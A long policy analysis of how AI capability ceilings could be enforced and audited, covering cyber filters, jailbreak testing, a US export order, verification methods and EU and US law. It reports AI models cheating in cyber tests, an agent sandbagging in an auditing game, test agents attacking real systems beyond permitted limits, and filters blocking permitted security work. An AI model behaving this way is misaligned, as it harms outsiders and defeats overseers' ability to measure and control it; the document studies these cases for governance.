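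When regulators check models one at a time, two models can each pass a ceiling and a user could still end up with one that exceeds it. Suppose the ceiling is a 20% success rate on some dangerous task. An open model succeeds 10% of the time and passes. A hosted model would succeed 60% of the time without its filters, but the filters block the task, so it passes if regulators test it with them on. If a user could raise the open model's success rate by 40% of the gap between the two, it would reach 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30%. That is over the limit, even though both developers complied.

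A strict ceiling would also forbid the hosted model, which might reduce the leak but might not stop it. A model without the dangerous ability could still excel at the harmless work around it, and nobody has tested how much that work alone would help.

A test of an open-weight model could include help from the best hosted models, but the result would hold only until a better hosted model came out. An open model that passed in March could then exceed the limit in September even if its published weights had not changed.

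## Blocking a task when the model is used

A developer that hosts its model can leave a dangerous ability in the weights and use filters to stop most users from reaching it. This limits access rather than ability, so it can't satisfy a strict ceiling, only a looser one that takes the filters into account. Retraining isn't a threat as long as nobody steals the weights and the developer controls any fine-tuning.

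On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but no cybersecurity filters, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic also planned to give vetted biologists a version with the biology filters off and the cybersecurity filters on. Every version has the same underlying ability, but the filters restrict which tasks each group of users can use it for.

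### From probe to fallback

In the models' system card, Anthropic describes a two-stage cyber filter. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation, which adds little computation because the model produces that activity anyway. If the probe flags something, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate language model, examines the conversation. The filter then uses the outputs of both the probe and the classifier to determine whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model uses tools.

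If a block needs both stages to agree, their rates multiply:

share of requests blocked = share the probe flags × share of those the classifier blocks

Suppose the probe flags 99.5% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the classifier then blocks 99% of the harmful requests it receives and 20% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages block 98.5% of all harmful requests and 2% of all harmless ones. The classifier removes most of the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch harmful requests that the probe missed.

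In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get an error with a reason, unless they turn on rerouting. Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. But the system can still do whatever the fallback model can do. Opus 4.8 built two full exploits on ExploitBench with its safeguards off, so it needs filters of its own. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash*, those filters cut the share of known flaws it could reproduce in one test from nearly 80% to 1%.

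When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. The test supports that conclusion only for people who ask openly, because nobody in it was trying to get past the filters.

The evidence that blocking works is weaker for people who do try to get around it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks, and didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days.

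Rerouting also stops working as a limit if the fallback model becomes as capable as the original. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later narrowed the filter so that it caught far fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says that since 24 July, the biology requests Fable 5 still blocks have gone to Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on virology questions. Anthropic justifies the rerouting by saying that Opus 5 remains weaker at long, autonomous research, where the company expects most of the risk. But rerouting can hardly make a difference for a short factual question, so any protection there has to come from the narrower weapons filters on both models.

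### Drawing the line

In July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's filters should and shouldn't stop.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
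| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a "safety margin". With this margin, the classifier blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier blocks some of the benign work too.

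The distinction between high-risk and low-risk searches is hard for a classifier to apply because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, which nobody can tell from the request. The classifier would have to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The distinction also changes without any decision by Anthropic, because a search becomes low-risk as soon as a competitor's model can do it.

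### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocks it from searching compiled programs, a distinction that a classifier can detect. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the machine instructions that a computer runs. Companies that sell closed-source software usually ship only the compiled version.

The rule uses the type of file as a clue to who is asking, since people who write software have its source code and attackers often don't. The clue is imperfect because anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of an open-source program, while independent researchers who look for flaws in commercial software often have only the compiled version. As thezvi noticed, the rule favours companies that share only compiled programs, since it stops outsiders from using Opus 5 to search their products for flaws.

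Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in open-source programs, so the rule also gave the public almost all of the restricted model's ability to find them. The filters still block the step from flaw to exploit, at which Opus 5 was already weaker than Mythos 5.

### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all of those sessions are probably harmless. If 40 sessions in every 1,000 set off a filter and one in 1,000 is an attack, at least 39 of those 40 are harmless.

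The burden on honest users also varies widely between models. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult science and engineering tasks, Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of calls to the model, spread over 26% of attempts. For Opus 5, they flagged 5% of calls, spread over 4% of attempts. The tasks include computational biology and making AI chips run faster, so the cyber filter may not be responsible for most of these blocks. If each block is equally disruptive, a filter that stops 99% of attacks and 26% of honest attempts has a Targetedness Ratio of about 4. If it stops only 4% of honest attempts, the ratio is about 25.

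The blocks probably lowered Fable 5's score as well. Fable 5 scored 33.7% with Opus 4.8 taking over the flagged requests, and Opus 4.8 alone scored 18.7%. If the flagged attempts were no harder than the rest and Opus 4.8 did all the work on them, Fable 5 would have scored about 39% without filters. This estimate is rough, but a paying customer would notice a five-point loss.

Anthropic expected Opus 5's filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's while still catching nearly as many harmful requests. thezvi thought this was a great tradeoff for anyone who can accept catching 99% of them instead of 100%, and wondered why Anthropic couldn't make the same change to Fable 5.

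Blocking affects security workers the most, because penetration testing and bug bounty work (finding and reporting flaws for a reward) fall in a blocked category. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users found the safeguards too broad. Defenders can apply for exemptions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The company later announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code.

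A filter can block work that its developer has said it should allow. In July, Anthropic listed taking malware apart to study it as benign work that the filter should allow. On a help page from the autumn, Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and advises anyone affected to apply for verification. Either the company changed what it intends to block, or the classifier has trouble telling people who study malware from people who write it.

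### Limits that users could not see

In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas that Fable 5's filters covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users whenever a request went to the weaker model. Section 1.5 of the system card listed a fourth area, frontier model development, which included building the software that prepares training data and designing AI chips.

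Under the original wording, preserved in Willison (2026), these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still respond, with no switch to another model, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

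Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but a filter also applies to people who ignore the terms. Hiding the filter also has a practical advantage, because people trying to get around a visible block can see which attempts have failed.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was "not at all keen" on a model that silently corrupts its answers to protect Anthropic's goals, and described widespread outrage among researchers. The practical objection is that a user who gets poor advice on chip design can't tell whether the filter or the model caused it, and so won't switch to another tool or report a false alarm. A safety researcher could waste weeks on a result that the filter had spoiled.

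Hidden limits are even worse for anyone trying to enforce a ceiling. An outside tester measuring the public model's skill at AI research might have set off the filter, recorded a low score and had no reason to doubt it. The effect would have been the same as sandbagging by the developer, even if Anthropic was targeting competitors rather than testers.

Anthropic gave in within two days and stopped concealing the limit, but kept the limit itself. The system card's changelog for 11 June records a new version of section 1.5, under which flagged requests go to an Opus model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes the company's announcement that the switch would be visible, as it was for the other filters.

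### The June order

A day later, the US government forced both models off the market. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

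Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

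On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the version without cyber filters, therefore came back before Fable 5, which has them. This sequence makes sense if the government cared mainly about who could use the cyber abilities, because it had a list of Mythos 5's users and could not have had one for Fable 5's.

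Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes this filter as the fix that ended an 18-day standoff. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

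### Repairing code or attacking it

Anthropic said Amazon's finding amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In its first statement, Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known. It later reported that Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order did almost nothing to keep this ability from attackers, because those models stayed on sale. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

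A filter can't cleanly separate requests to repair software from requests to attack it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and careful programmers often test the fix with code that triggers the flaw. An attacker can use the same output against machines that nobody has updated. The wording of a request may therefore not reveal whether the user intends routine maintenance or the first step of an attack.

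Whether Amazon found a breach depends on the rule. If the filters must stop whatever the developer set them to stop, this was a breach, because Anthropic concedes that the technique opened up something inside its safety margin. If Fable 5 must not help attackers more than other available models do, it wasn't one, at least on Anthropic's evidence. The government never explained publicly which rule it was applying. Anthropic published a list after the order that classes fixing known flaws as benign and building exploits as high-risk, but this doesn't settle the question because Amazon's report contained some of each.

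Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the company blocked more of the work it had just defended as routine. Less than a month later, it let every user of Opus 5 search source code for flaws.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

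Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with Commerce's order. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Commerce also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything. Handing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5's users receive answers and never see its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that potential access to a technology is not a release.

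Its best reply is probably that users could distill the model by training a rival on its answers. But the rule on releases already excludes compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model isn't a release.

This is a problem for enforcing task limits through export law. Giving someone a model's weights would probably count as a release, so the law fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, even though a government can withdraw only hosted models.

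### The case for acting

An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security agencies had strengthened their defences, which might take a few weeks. The government was trying to forcibly extend what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

The order is easier to defend than its critics usually allow. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could do serious damage without safeguards, so preventing that damage depended on the filters. Amazon's report reached the government within three days of the release, and British testers had already made progress towards a much broader bypass. On 12 June, officials couldn't know how far the gap in the filters extended. Pausing a hosted model is also far easier to reverse than a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Even Transformer, which called the order arbitrary, argued that private companies shouldn't decide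 what risks society has to bear. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent process set out in law.

These arguments support a short pause with stated reasons, but Commerce gave no reasons, which left room for other explanations. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two possible ones: a dispute about sharing the model with a South Korean telecommunications company, and the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing for two weeks, though nobody had reported a problem with their access. If the aim was to gain time to strengthen defences, cutting off these defenders was counterproductive.

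### Enforcing a limit that nobody had defined

Neither the government nor the companies had a written limit to compare Amazon's report with, or a test that would have shown when the problem was fixed. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. The controls ended after the company blocked one technique, but blocking it doesn't show how many others still work.

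Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it unlocks, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools rates 0, whatever its other scores. Assessors may use their judgement to raise a rating but not to lower it.

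On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would rate 0, and an agreed scale might have prevented the shutdown. But the scale has a weakness, because it measures each jailbreak against what is already available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that uncovered it then would have been serious but would rate 0 today. This is sensible for an old flaw that every scanner detects. But as stronger models become widely available, a jailbreak that exposes a very dangerous ability could also rate 0, because attackers can get the same ability elsewhere.

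The scale also rates a bypass after somebody has found it. A regulator would still need a limit to test the system against before release. With invented figures, it might read:

The public system fails if outside testers with 500 hours can get it to build working exploits for more than one of 50 patched flaws. These are flaws that the fallback model cannot exploit even with its own filters off. The system also fails if its filters block more than 2% of an agreed sample of ordinary repair requests.

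Under this rule, officials could have checked Amazon's report against an agreed set of flaws, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix. The cap on blocked repairs matters because every false alarm wastes programmers' time without affecting the regulator. Without the cap, a developer under pressure will block more, as Anthropic did in June.

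## What outside evaluators can check

Most of the figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic, which sells both. A regulator enforcing a ceiling would want them from an independent third-party evaluator, such as a government institute or an auditing organisation. What the evaluator can establish depends mainly on how much access it has.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal states and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal activity and the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. A finer division is more useful for ceilings because different kinds of access within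 one level can support different claims.

A tester with only the public interface can still prove that a ceiling has been breached. A tester's failure to find a breach is evidence about the whole system, including its filters, so it can support a looser ceiling but not a strict one. Anthropic hired three outside firms to attack Opus 5 with its cyber filters on. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the set tasks, by a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on the others. 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed every task with 150 attempts at each. These results suggest that a skilled team with 100 hours can occasionally get past the filters, but they don't show what Opus 5 can do with the filters off.

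To verify a strict ceiling, the tester needs a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse and runs without classifiers. The tester should also see the model's written reasoning, which helps distinguish a refusal or a deliberately poor attempt from a real limit.

Reading transcripts can also keep evaluators from overestimating a model, which can appear to break a ceiling because it found the answer somewhere the tester left accessible by mistake. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models for cheating in cyber tests. All five used workarounds or forbidden actions, in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

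Testers with access to a model's internal activity can run probes on it. The results can support a claim that the model recognised a test, or a suspicion that it is hiding something. They can't show that the model lacks an ability, and in the auditing game they raised false suspicions about a harmless model.

Evaluators who are allowed to fine-tune a finished model can check the strongest claim about it, that it stays below the limit even after training on the forbidden task. *Expanding External Access* likewise says that fine-tuning a model on the evaluators' own data gives a more reliable upper bound on its ability.

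Training records are evidence of how the developer built the model. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Outsiders have to take its word for that, although the training data and logs could probably show whether it is true. Records could also show that a company had trained a model to fail particular tests.

A rule that no model may have a certain ability also covers models a company doesn't release. Anthropic disclosed in July that one such model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, had broken into outside systems during a cyber test. No customer could have tested that model. Access before release also lets testers report their findings while the developer can still easily change its plans.

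### Two verdicts on Opus 5

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5's cyber abilities fall short of Mythos 5's. AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 (versions saved during training) and found that they performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic published both its own findings and AISI's, the latter word for word, in the same system card.

AISI used three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Like The Last Ones, Doing Life is a company network, but it has some basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system.

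| Range | Opus 5 (early checkpoints) | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Solved in 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable | Comparable |
| Doing Life | Reached step 22 of 23, but completed fewer steps on average than the other two | Reached step 21 | Reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved, 3 of 5 flags at best | Not solved, fewer steps on average than Opus 5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

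Both verdicts can be right because they concern different tasks. AISI built its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which a model must find and link to succeed. Its judgement of similar ability covers attacks on small, poorly secured networks by an attacker who is already inside. Anthropic's lower verdict rests mostly on tests in which a model has to turn a memory error into a new exploit, which an attacker who has found a reused password may never need. On Firefox, Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at creating such exploits.

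The difference in tasks is probably only part of the explanation. Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which, like AISI's ranges, simulates attacks on networks. The monitoring in CyScenarioBench responds to the attacker, whereas nobody acts on the alarms in AISI's ranges. Opus 5 may perform less well when defences respond to its attack.

AISI also made too few attempts to detect a moderate gap. With eight successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 44% to 97%, which is wide enough to contain both Firefox success rates (52% and 88%). A tester would need about 25 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling apart two models with those rates, and each attempt on these ranges can use 100 million tokens.

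The choice of checkpoint may also matter. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. A newer checkpoint did so in six of ten and was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The difference between three and six out of ten could be due to chance, but AISI described the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger. The released Opus 5 may therefore be better or worse than the checkpoints AISI had.

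A regulator enforcing a fixed limit wouldn't have to settle which model is stronger. In AISI's tests, an unfinished model succeeded in eight of ten attempted takeovers, which would break almost any ceiling on attacking small company networks. The disagreement over which model is stronger would matter much more under a rule that no public model may match Mythos 5, because Opus 5 could comply according to Anthropic's tests but not AISI's.

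AISI has since had to build harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Outside testers make mistakes, and a developer whose model has just failed a ceiling check will look for them. A fair procedure would let the developer ask for a second run.

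### Four levels of assurance

Access is only part of what makes an audit trustworthy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can justify. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
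|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model with filters on or off, its reasoning and a few internal documents, for weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, staff interviews, for months | Cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
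| AAL-3, high | White-box access to every model, training data and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

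At the first level, auditors might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That result depends on the test as much as on the model. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its release procedure. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sampled are typical.

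Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Those levels make sense when an audit mainly checks a company's voluntary promises. Under a ceiling, the company has much more to lose from an honest result, and Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels where incentives to cut corners are strong. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. A ceiling adopted now would therefore have to rely on audits that are good at catching carelessness but would often miss fraud.

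An auditor can rely less on the company's honesty by doing the elicitation itself. If the auditor chooses the tasks, writes the scaffold and fine-tunes the model, the company has fewer ways to produce a falsely low score. The company could still hide a stronger model, train one that resists fine-tuning, or give the auditor a different model from the one it sells.

(Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the work well, and they would also benefit from more demand for it.)

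### Proving which model the auditor tested

The simplest way to check for a swapped model is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The auditor computes the hash of the weights it tests, and an inspector later does the same for the weights in use. Matching hashes mean the files are identical, but a mismatch shows only that something has changed. The developer may have trained the model further, or merely rounded the weights to make it cheaper to run. AISI's early checkpoints of Opus 5 would presumably have failed a comparison with the released model, and the hashes would not have shown how much the difference mattered.

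A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the system answering customers is running that file. Some secure chips can provide this evidence. When such a chip loads a program and a set of weights, it computes their hashes and signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's published key. This procedure, called attestation, requires trust in the manufacturer and the physical chip. Brundage and colleagues therefore include destructive testing of sample chips at AAL-4, to look for signs of tampering.

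Cryptographic proofs can reduce the need to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a hash of its secret weights and can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. Producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so a developer could more easily prove a random sample of answers than all of them. A similar proof could show that a particular training run produced particular weights, and Brundage and colleagues list such a "proof of training" among the records for AAL-3.

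Their proposal for AAL-2 is easier to carry out. Auditors record a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model in use. Suppose an auditor records the tested model's answers to 200 questions and later puts the same questions to the public model. If a substitute would give the same answer 97% of the time, and its mismatches are independent, its chance of matching on all 200 is

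0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 440. In practice, the same weights can give slightly different answers on different chips, so the auditor has to tolerate a few mismatches and ask more questions. Rerouting complicates the comparison further, because some requests to a product like Fable 5 go to another model altogether.

An inspector who wants to know what customers can do with a model has to verify the filters and instructions around it as well as its weights. For example, one of the hidden limits that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 would have altered the user's prompt, which leaves the weights and their hash unchanged.

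Hashes, attestation and cryptographic proofs establish which model ran and by what procedure, so they rule out a swap to a different model. None of them shows that the model performed as well as it could. Oak, the model that hid its hacking skill in the auditing game, would have had the same hash in the test as in use, and a developer could have supplied a valid proof for every wrong answer. An auditor still needs permission to train the model to look for sandbagging.

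### When a test reaches real systems

Evaluators checking a strict ceiling on software attacks have to run the model without its safeguards and tell it to attack something. In several such tests in 2026, the attacks reached real targets.

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes their review of 122 runs of one exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert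 and has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. Some tasks were faulty and led agents to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes acted outside the permitted limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all in tests that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and deleted records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts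 and missed one of the four incidents. It later scanned 481 million and found no other cases as serious.

The models closest to a capability ceiling are also the ones most able to do damage during a test. The obvious precaution is to cut off their internet access. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. It has also moved some tests into full simulation. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI describes a test in which another language model simulated the entire environment, so that nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system.

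However, a model cut off from the internet may score below what real attackers could achieve with it, because they can download tools and look things up. Testers can reduce this gap by copying tools and documents into the closed network in advance. A simulation may also change how the model behaves. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

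Anthropic has also set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements are hard to object to after four incidents in one partner's tests. But they let a developer decide who is competent to test its models, and a small evaluator that can't afford the required security could lose access.

### Who can demand a test

Most outside testing still depends on the developer's consent. The European Commission has the broadest power to proceed without it. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when a company hasn't supplied enough information to judge whether it complies with the Act, or when the office is investigating a risk to the Union as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI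 models, block market access* that the Commission has had these powers since 2 August and can also restrict a model's access to the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how evaluations work, including the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information (the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text). Its second article lets the European Commission ask for access through the programming interface, internal access, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. With the weights, the Commission's experts would be technically able to fine-tune a model and look for hidden abilities. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* notes that the draft also listed access to "inspect and modify". On paper,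 this is nearly everything an auditor of a strict ceiling would want.

The main gap in what the Commission can check is unreleased models. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

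This summer's incidents are now testing that exemption. The AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Both companies had answered two rounds of questions by late November (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that it does once a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. Formal proceedings could open as early as December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies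 as probes loom*).

If Scannell is right, a European ceiling could apply to a model only from the day it goes on sale. The Commission official's reading helps only a little, because it brings a model under the Act after the damage has begun.

As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, under SB 53 California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can then verify what the companies say. The aim is to gather evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. Outsiders can read documents and the state learns about serious incidents, but the law doesn't require companies to submit their models for independent testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for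 such testing, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent assessment of AI, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The bills establish who counts as a qualified verifier, but the state has not yet decided whether anyone must hire one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called them a first step towards a system with more mandatory audits.

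New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. For checking a ceiling, these laws have the same basic limitation as California's SB 53. Outsiders can learn what a company intends to measure from its published framework and what has already gone wrong from incident reports, but they can't get a model's success rate without its safeguards from either.

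The federal framework is voluntary, so officials see only what a developer agrees to show them. That can still be valuable, because companies have good reasons to want the government's help with classified threats. But a developer that expects its model to fail a test can decline to take part.

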